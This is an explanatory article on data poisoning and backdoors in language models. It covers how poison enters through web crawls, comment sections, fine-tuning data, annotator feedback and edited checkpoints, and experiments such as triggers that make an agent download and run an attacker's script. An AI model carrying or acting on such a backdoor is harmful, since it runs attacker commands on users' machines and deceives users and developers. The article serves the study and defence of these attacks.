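# Data poisoning of language models, and whether poisoned models that work together can cause a combined harm

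## What is data poisoning, and how are language models combined?

Data poisoning means planting examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model later behaves as an attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first demonstration on deep neural networks to 2017. Researchers digitally added stickers to pictures of stop signs in an image classifier's training data, which caused the classifier to misread particular signs.

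Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed to the same attack because their developers gather text from the public web, contractors and other companies. Many are also assembled from parts. Developers train a model in several stages, average the weights of separate training runs, connect models so that one's output becomes another's input, and train new models on the answers of existing ones. An attacker may be able to poison only one of these parts, or two attackers may each poison a different one. This raises the question of whether several poisons, each weak or harmless alone, can combine to cause greater harm.

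### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes; when the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts its weights. A model has billions of these weights, each a number, and together they come to encode rules that no programmer wrote. A planted behaviour is therefore stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, and nobody can find it by looking for a suspicious line of code.

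Most training consists of next-token prediction. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous amount of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to let the model handle longer text. The result is a base model, which continues text well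 but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training teaches the base model to answer prompts well. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. One approach first trains a reward model, a separate network that learns to score the better answer higher. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

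PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it. The rule might check whether the answer to a sum is correct.

Developers order these stages differently. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 8B went from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, then DPO and a further alignment stage. One line of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so it had no fine-tuning data to poison. Poison planted in fine-tuning data would have to persist through two later stages in OLMo 2 7B and three in Apertus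 1.5 8B.

### A poisoned summariser

In an invented example, a news service trains a model to summarise business articles, using 100,000 pairs of an article and its summary. An attacker has supplied 200 of the pairs. Each of their articles mentions a fictitious company, Tarnwick Mills, and each summary praises the company whatever the article reports. After training, when an article mentions Tarnwick Mills, the model adds praise for the company to its summary. It summarises other articles as well as it would have without the attacker's pairs.

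The planted behaviour is a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when a certain trigger is present. Here the trigger is the company's name, but it could also be a topic, a date or a style of writing. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training set, in this case 0.2%. This is different from the number of poisoned examples, here 200. As training sets grow, the rate can fall even while the number rises.

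The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the intended behaviour appears. If the news service tries 500 new articles that mention Tarnwick Mills and finds praise in 430 of the summaries, the attack success rate is 86%. A clean model would also praise the company sometimes, perhaps in 60 of the 500 summaries, so the poison does not account for the whole 86%. To check how precise the backdoor is, the news service can also test the model on articles that do not mention the company and on articles about a firm with a similar name, such as Tarnwick Hill.

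An attack's success rate depends on what counts as a success, so a 90% rate in one paper may not be comparable to a 90% rate in another. Fendley and colleagues define the rate as the average of a success function that gives each output a value from 0 to 1, which allows for partial successes such as faint praise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that produces gibberish and counted it as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50. For another backdoor, they counted how often the model switched from English to German. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, counted harmful answers.

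Researchers have trained models that closely resemble the summariser. In one of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained summarisers to give their output a chosen slant, which they called adversarial spin. Wan and colleagues trained models to associate the names James Bond and Joe Biden with positive sentiment. Yan and colleagues trained a model to respond, when the backdoor was active, as if its prompt had contained an extra instruction, such as one to describe Biden negatively.

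An attacker could produce the same summariser without touching the news service's data. Weight poisoning means changing a model's weights directly, by editing them or by malicious fine-tuning, before others use the model. The attacker might download an unpoisoned summariser, train it to praise Tarnwick Mills, and offer it for download under an innocent name. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, calls this model poisoning.

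Data poisoning and weight poisoning differ in practice in who trains the model. A data poisoner does not control the training, or any filtering that comes before it, and so cannot be sure the poisoned examples will work. A weight poisoner trains the model and can test it before handing it over, but must then persuade someone to use it.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

Data poisoning changes a model's weights, while prompt injection changes only what the model reads. News reports often confuse the two. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) writes the shift in weights caused by poisoned data as $\Delta\theta = \theta' - \theta_{\text{clean}}$, where $\theta'$ denotes the weights after poisoned training. An injection instead adds an instruction $\delta$ to the query $x$.

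An attacker using injection to slant the summariser would hide a line in a press release instructing any software that summarises it to praise Tarnwick Mills. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. The injection works only on texts that contain the line, and it stops working when someone deletes the line. The poisoned summariser, by contrast, praises the company for every customer, even when it summarises articles the attacker has never seen, until its operator retrains or replaces it.

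Poisoning and prompt injection also require different access. Vassilev and colleagues associate data poisoning with control of some training data, and model poisoning with control of the model's weights. To inject a prompt, an attacker only needs to be able to query the model or alter a web page or document that it will read.

Some systems look up documents in a database and paste them into the prompt before the model answers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses planted documents in such databases under the heading of poisoning, but by the definitions above this is an attack on the input, because no training takes place. Poisoning and input attacks can also work together. For example, a sentence on a web page might contain the trigger for a backdoor that someone planted in the model months before.

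### What attackers want

The simplest aim of data poisoning is to degrade a model's output. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes availability attacks, which make a model less useful overall, from integrity attacks, which implant a specific behaviour. The backdoor of Souly and colleagues has features of both, because it makes the model produce gibberish, but only after the trigger.

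Other attackers want readers to believe something false or one-sided. The praise for Tarnwick Mills is one example, and political slant is another. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues added left-leaning or right-leaning answers to a fine-tuning set. The model then showed the same slant on subjects that the added answers had not covered.

A third target is the model's refusals. Developers train assistants to decline harmful requests, and a backdoor can disable this behaviour for anyone who knows the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary-sounding sentence as the trigger and trained the model to comply with harmful requests that contained it. The attacker in this case is probably also the user, whereas in the summariser case the user is deceived.

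The last aim is to cause an unwanted action. An agent is a program that uses a language model's output to run code, send messages or call other software, then returns the results to the model for its next step. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoned coding assistants that suggest insecure code. A programmer may catch the flaw before the code is used, but an agent may run the code without anyone checking it.

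### Triggered effects and constant slight biases

Some poisoning works without a trigger. For example, an attacker might poison a summariser so that it always describes every company slightly more favourably. No single summary would look wrong, and there would be no trigger to find.

The attack success rate is a poor measure of a small bias spread across a model's outputs. If a clean model writes favourable summaries of half the articles and a poisoned one does so for 53%, a tester has to compare averages, which takes roughly 4,000 summaries from each model by the usual statistical standards. A backdoor with an 86% success rate appears only when its trigger is present, but a handful of tests that include the trigger would reveal it.

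Many cases fall between the two. A poison that acts on every text about politics has a trigger in the formal sense, but users would encounter it every day. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks in which nobody has to alter the input, because the poisoned behaviour appears on texts that already meet the attacker's criteria. The summariser would qualify, because journalists already use the company's name in their articles.

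### Four ways in which components meet

A component is any part that someone can poison separately: a dataset, a training stage, an adapter, a model or an agent. A combined harm appears when several poisoned components are used together, and appears much less or not at all when only one is used. Components can be combined through successive training stages, by merging weights, by exchanging messages, or by training one model on another's output. The later questions about combination cover these four ways in order.

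Successive training stages update the same weights. The fine-tuning data may come from one supplier and the preference pairs from another, and neither supplier has to know what the other delivered. Sanderson and colleagues study this situation, with a different attacker at each stage. A later stage can weaken, strengthen or have no effect on the poisoning from an earlier one.

Merging combines models by doing arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. In the simplest version, the developer averages the corresponding weights, so a connection with strength 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other has strength 0.4 in the merged model. Large developers also merge models. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran the second phase of Olmo 3 32B's base training twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the results. People also merge adapters, which are small sets of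 added weights that change a base model's behaviour and are easy to share. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that attackers could use adapters as a distribution channel, because a user can merge a malicious adapter with harmless ones without seeing the data it was trained on.

In a pipeline, models exchange messages, but their weights don't change. One model might search the web, a second summarise the results, and a third write and send an email based on the summary. Each model's output becomes the next model's input, so a poisoned model early in the pipeline can influence later models in the same way as an attacker using prompt injection. It could slant the facts that later models receive. It could also, at least in principle, write the phrase that triggers a backdoor in a later model.

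One model's output can also become another's training data. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 partly on synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the computing for the family's synthetic data at about 4.9 million graphics-processor hours. As part of that work, the developers discarded reinforcement-learning prompts that a model already solved too often. A model can therefore influence another's training both through the text it writes and through the examples developers drop because of its results. As in a pipeline, only text passes between the models, but here the text changes the receiving model's weights, and the change remains after the first model is no longer used.

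## Where can poison enter, and how much does it take?

Poison can enter a language model through the web pages that developers collect for pretraining, the smaller datasets they use for fine-tuning, the human judgements behind preference tuning, or a finished model that somebody downloads. Anyone can write on the public web, but an attacker cannot know which pages a developer will keep. The few people who can reach the later stages have a better idea of where their poison will end up.

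### Scraped web pages

Most pretraining text comes from crawls, in which software visits web pages and stores copies. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could exploit the delay between when someone checks a page and when someone trains on it.

Carlini and colleagues call their first attack a split-view attack. It works on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the content again. When the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, the attacker buys it and puts new content at the old address. The curators saw the original page, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version.

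Their second attack, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism soon after it appears, but dataset makers work from snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia made at particular times. If an attacker changes an article just before a snapshot, the change stays in the copy even after an editor corrects the live page.

Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 work that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or by their figures about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining collection. The 0.27% figure looks too high for current data. It implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of the collection, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the version used to train Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a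 public archive of web pages.

Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could get into that larger part through comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities. The first is the chance that a page has a comment section, and 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had one. The second is the chance that the comment remains after software has reduced the page to plain text. To measure this without posting on live sites, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% of the pairs remained in the plain text.

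The third probability is that the page passes the developer's filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, or 5.5% overall. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is then

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

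This is a rough estimate. Some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not reveal, which would make the true figure lower, and other developers' filters differ from those used for Dolma 3. The same method also ruled out automated advertisements as a route. Advertisers place text on millions of pages they do not own, but that text usually loads separately and does not appear in the plain text that a crawl yields.

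Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted factual claims kept their meaning. A false claim in normal prose is therefore more likely to survive this step than a strange string of characters.

### Fine-tuning data and human feedback

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and developers often assemble them from other people's collections. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a fairly typical set for an agent that writes terminal commands, using 135,274 examples from five published collections and about 15,000 safety examples from a sixth. They treated all of it as clean, but a developer who copies this approach is trusting six sources to supply clean data.

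In a set of this size, 100 poisoned examples would make up about 0.07%, which may be enough for an attack to work. Wan and colleagues, who ran the James Bond experiment described earlier, also attacked Google's text model T5 in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). According to Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were enough to give an arbitrary word or phrase a negative association.

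It is less clear how easily an attacker could get those 100 examples into the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues say developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning the web.

Poison can also enter through human feedback. A malicious annotator who compares answers for preference tuning could add a trigger to harmful requests and mark the harmful answer as better each time. Rando and Tramèr studied this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). If the developer uses a reward model, the attack involves one more step than poisoning supervised fine-tuning, because the reward model has to learn the backdoor before the language model can.

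Preference datasets can also be small. Hu and colleagues used 9,369 pairs, so 100 poisoned pairs would have made up more than 1% of them. One annotator could poison a share of the preference data that almost no attacker could reach in pretraining.

### Downloaded checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. People who download one get whatever its maker trained into it, and any changes that anyone with access to the file has made since.

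Security tools for downloaded models mostly protect against malicious program code, not poisoning. Some file formats can carry code that runs when the user loads the model, and researchers have found malicious files of this kind on public model-sharing sites. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes two defenses, a safer file format and scanners that look for hidden code. Neither defense covers how the model behaves. A poisoned checkpoint can get past both because it contains only numbers and no malicious program.

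Coding agents make this more serious because they can run commands. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 report by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, describes attacks on the post-training supply chain of these agents. The attacker poisons a dataset or checkpoint that a developer later uses, which can let the attacker run code on someone else's machine (remote code execution).

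An attacker who edits a model's weights directly may need to make very few changes. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), they chose rarely active neurons and repurposed them to recognise a trigger and force the model to output a command. In one demonstration, the trigger was a change of date. The agent otherwise behaved normally in standard safety tests.

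This attack, which the researchers named Lazarus, needs write access to the stored model. An attacker could get that through a compromised account or storage system, so companies that train their own models are exposed, as are those that download them.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how much poison an attacker needs in pretraining. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of a large training set is an enormous amount of text.

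Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (essentially, the model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran each setup with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

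The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. After training, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 counted as a success. The attack did not work with 100 documents. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for models of different sizes, after they had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

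The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each training set that is, and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the set.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share formed by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
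| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of more than 40 from the smallest run to the largest, while the number of poisoned documents stays the same. The share falls because a developer who trains a larger model on more text increases only the total. If success depended on the share, an attacker would have to write 155,000 documents for the largest run to match the effect of 3,600 in the smallest. If it depends on the count, the attacker needs the same 250 documents in both runs, and the larger training set only offers more places to put them.

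The main experiment can't quite separate these effects, because model size and data grew together. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues kept the model the same. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poison for the backdoor that switches from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar success rates, even though some had trained on far more clean text.

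The one exception was when the team packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the group of texts that the training algorithm processes before each adjustment of the weights. The attack then took more of them. The team suggests that the model has to be adjusted on poisoned data a certain number of separate times, so packing examples together wastes some of them. A real attacker's documents would probably be too thinly scattered for this to matter.

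In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave the same result. The Llama models kept refusing when the trigger was absent or when a similar phrase replaced it.

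The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, measured straight after pretraining. People have since tended to treat it as a general answer to how much poison a language model takes, which goes well beyond the experiment. Souly and colleagues did not put those models through realistic post-training, so their results don't show whether the backdoor would have survived in a finished assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also left open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a specific context, would need more examples.

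Document length also complicates the 250-document threshold. Graf and colleagues use the threshold to estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million web pages, which automated commenting could manage. But their 250 documents would be web pages that each contain a short poisoned comment. At 37.5 words each, the comments would total about 9,400 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the original experiment. The same threshold may not hold for so much less poisoned text.

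### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues, most of them at or supported by Anthropic and several at American universities, addressed two of the questions earlier work had left open. They planted a harmful action instead of gibberish, and trained the poisoned models into working agents before testing them.

They trained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used the design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 short documents, judging by the document counts they give for smaller doses. Every model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, which turned it into an agent that answers requests with terminal commands. The planted behaviour was to give a command that downloads a script from the attacker's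 address and runs it. Because the model stores only the address, the attacker could change the script at any time.

The team compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything more.

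They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were imitation conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the connection between the trigger and the command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note describing a software change. Declarations worked much better. At 4 billion parameters with the file-path trigger, their success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. Declarations are also harder to recognise, which makes them harder to filter out of the data.

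The 92.7% needs some unpacking. For each test request, the team drew 32 responses from the model and counted a success if at least one contained the attacker's command. Suppose every request were alike and each response had the same independent probability $p$ of containing the command. The chance of at least one hit would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, and setting this equal to 0.927 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.073^{1/32} \approx 0.079.$$

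A model that produced the command in about 8% of its responses could therefore reach the headline figure.

However, the requests were not alike, and Hu and colleagues also report a success rate of 50.9% per response. The two numbers are compatible because some requests triggered the backdoor nearly every time and others hardly ever, and further successes on the same request do not raise the 32-response figure. The 8% is therefore a lower limit, far below the measured rate. A user whose request contained such a path would have had about an even chance of getting the attacker's command on the first try.

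These are the results for declarations after all the post-training, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | File path, at least 1 hit in 32 | File path, per response | Rare string, at least 1 hit in 32 | Rare string, per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rare string was a much weaker trigger than the file path, though its test was also harder. The string appeared in a message or log excerpt attached to an unrelated task, while the file-path requests were about setting up software, where a download command is less out of place. Clean models never produced the command in any test. The poisoned models did not produce it on 300 ordinary command requests, and they scored about as well as the clean models on tests of ability.

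The team counted a success whenever the model wrote the command. They did not count executions, but a second model judged that 98.5% of the commands in the file-path test would have worked if run.

The 0.1% dose is far more than 250 documents, so the team also tested smaller doses. With the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.8% of requests produced at least one hit in 32 tries when the dose was 50,000 documents, and 1.4% did when it was 2,500. Less poison is unlikely to work better, and these were single runs, so the difference is probably noise. With 250 documents, none of the three model sizes produced any hits after post-training.

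This result doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in almost every way. Writing a particular command is a more exact task than writing gibberish, and these models had gone through post-training before the test. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much poisoned text. The zero does show that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough.

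### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Hu and colleagues conclude that vulnerability increases with model size. Their averages do rise, but individual runs at the two smaller sizes overlapped. With the file-path trigger, the 0.6-billion-parameter models ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% on the 32-response measure, and the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Only the 4-billion-parameter models were clearly separate from the rest, at 87.9% to 96.7%. Three sizes, all small by current standards, are also a weak basis for predicting the behavior of a model hundreds of times larger.

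Fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of model sizes. Bowen and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on poisoned data and concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Wan and colleagues had reported the same tendency in 2023. Both studies tested poison added late in training, so they don't measure how well poison from pretraining lasts.

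Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents had about the same effect at every model size. This suggests that larger and smaller models are equally vulnerable, although the results are often quoted as further evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. The 13-billion-parameter model did learn the backdoor from a much smaller share of its data, but that would show greater sensitivity only if clean text diluted the poison, and the team found very little dilution. Whether or not larger models are more sensitive, the team also points out that larger training sets draw on more sources, which gives an attacker more opportunities to plant the 250 documents.

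Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that the largest model they tested kept less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning than the smallest. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the statement favouring that company. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, this rate rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, an increase of 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest.

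The larger model had even received 20 times as much poisoned text, because poison made up 0.1% of each training set and its set was 20 times as big. The remaining effects are small enough to need caution, because the test used only 20 held-out statements for each of three pairs of companies, so one changed statement moves the average by 1.7 points. Still, these results show no sign that larger models retain the poison better.

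The kind of poison may explain the disagreement. A preference for Boeing has no trigger and affects the everyday answers that fine-tuning adjusts. A command tied to an unusual string or path can survive fine-tuning because the clean examples rarely if ever include that trigger. If this is right, larger models might be better both at remembering rare associations and at adopting new general habits, so whether they keep the poison would depend on what the attacker plants. Nobody has yet tested this by running both kinds of poison through the same training at the same model sizes.

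So far, larger models seem more vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data, while the evidence on pretraining is mixed. None of the experiments gives developers reason to think that a model is safe because it is large.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people have tried to influence language models through what they publish, but it is much harder to show that they have changed a model's weights. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the neuron-editing technique to attack checkpoints, according to Help Net Security. The malicious model files on public sites were real attacks, but they relied on code hidden in the files, not on poisoned training.

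The most discussed attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign online interference, exposed part of it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were awkward to use and had few human readers, so the group suggested that they might be meant mainly for the crawlers that collect text for AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

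NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, offered evidence that the strategy was working. In March 2025 it reported that when it asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims from the network, about a third of the answers repeated the claims. Some answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

Alyukov and colleagues argue instead, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), that chatbots were filling gaps in reliable coverage with whatever was available. When they questioned four chatbots, about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. These rates are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because the two audits used different questions and some of NewsGuard's deliberately led the chatbot towards the false claim.

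Neither audit can show that anyone poisoned a model's training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found the article during the conversation. That is an attack on the input, not on the training data. To demonstrate poisoning, researchers would have to switch off web search and compare a model trained on the network's articles with one trained without them. Some models may well have been trained on these articles, though, and the experiments on planted preferences make an effect plausible.

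In January 2026 *The Register* reported on Poison Fountain, a project by activists who openly aim to damage language models in general. It asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately faulty material, much of it computer code with subtle errors, so that AI crawlers will collect it. The organisers were encouraged by the finding that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model.

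That finding doesn't really support their plan. The 250 documents in the experiment all taught the models to associate one trigger with one result, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. Unrelated coding mistakes have no common trigger, and they compete with a huge amount of correct code on the same subjects. They also may not get past the filters. The organisers can count the pages they have served to crawlers, but that count doesn't show whether the poisoning worked.

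## How does poisoning change what a model does?

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the given answer more likely, whether the example is clean or poisoned. This process can create a backdoor without any extra step and without damaging the model's other behavior.

### Why a rare trigger works

For a training example with input $x$ and answer $y$, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. A probability near 1 gives a loss near 0, and the loss grows as the probability falls. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training set is poisoned, the average loss over the whole set is

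$$L(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta),$$

where the terms on the right contain the average losses on the clean and the poisoned examples.

In the invented summariser, $\varepsilon$ is 0.002, so the clean term has 499 times the weight of the poisoned one. If the two kinds of example gave different answers to the same inputs, the model would learn the clean answers. But if no clean article mentions Tarnwick Mills, the model can lower both terms at once by summarising normally when the name is absent and praising the company when it is present.

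A toy model with two weights shows how training gets there. Let the log-odds that a summary contains praise be $b + wt$, where $t$ is 1 if the article mentions Tarnwick Mills and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $b$ sets how often the model praises companies in general, and $w$ adds something extra for this one. Write $q$ for the resulting probability of praise, and let $a$ be 1 if the summary in the training set contains praise and 0 if it doesn't. Each training step then moves the weights in proportion to

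$$\text{pull on } b = \sum_{\text{all examples}} (a - q), \qquad \text{pull on } w = \sum_{\text{examples with the name}} (a - q).$$

Suppose 12% of the clean summaries contain praise and the model already matches that rate, with $b$ at about $-2$ and $w$ at 0. The 200 poisoned pairs pull both weights upward with a strength of $200 \times 0.88 = 176$. If $b$ rose enough to lift the general rate of praise by one percentage point, the 99,800 clean pairs would pull it back with a strength of $99{,}800 \times 0.01 = 998$, so $b$ hardly moves. Nothing pulls $w$ back, because $t$ is 0 in every clean pair. Once $w$ reaches about 3.8, the model praises Tarnwick Mills in 86% of the relevant summaries, and more training would raise that rate further.

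Clean examples that do contain the trigger change the result. With $n_p$ poisoned pairs and $n_c$ clean, unflattering pairs about the same company, the pulls on $w$ balance at

$$q = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}.$$

With 200 poisoned pairs and 200 clean pairs that contain the trigger, the model would praise the company half the time. If the trigger were a common word that appeared in 9,800 clean pairs, the rate would be 2%. Clean examples without the trigger are not in the formula, which fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The formula does not explain why that number was near 250, because it gives the end point of training and not how long the model takes to reach it.

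A language model has no single weight for a company's name. It represents "Tarnwick Mills" through features that it also uses for "Tarnwick Hill" and for other mills, so learned backdoors tend not to require an exact trigger. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can still activate a backdoor. They also found a characteristic pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. The poisoned models processed the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and their output became much less random. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction, which fairly describes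 what $w$ does in the toy model.

Image models offer more direct evidence that a backdoor can be nearly separate from everything else a model has learned. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) trained a clean and a backdoored version of an image classifier on the same task and subtracted the clean weights from the backdoored ones. They then added increasing amounts of the difference to the clean model. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the model put in the attacker's chosen class, rose sharply, while accuracy on ordinary images held steady.

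### Opinions, facts and the treatment of groups

Poisoning a model without a trigger is harder. To make the summariser praise all companies a little more, the attacker has to change $b$, and every clean pair counteracts that change. Adding 200 flattering summaries to the 99,800 clean ones would raise the general rate of praise from 12% to just under 12.2%. Raising it to 15% would take about 3,400 poisoned pairs, or 3.4% of the training set.

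An attacker can get around this by choosing a subject that has little clean text. The formula with $n_p$ and $n_c$ then applies to the subject instead of a trigger phrase. The training data may contain almost nothing that contradicts a false claim about an obscure chemical compound, whereas it would contain a great deal that contradicts one about aspirin. Experiments such as the planted preference for Boeing over Airbus fall somewhere between these cases, which may partly explain their modest effects.

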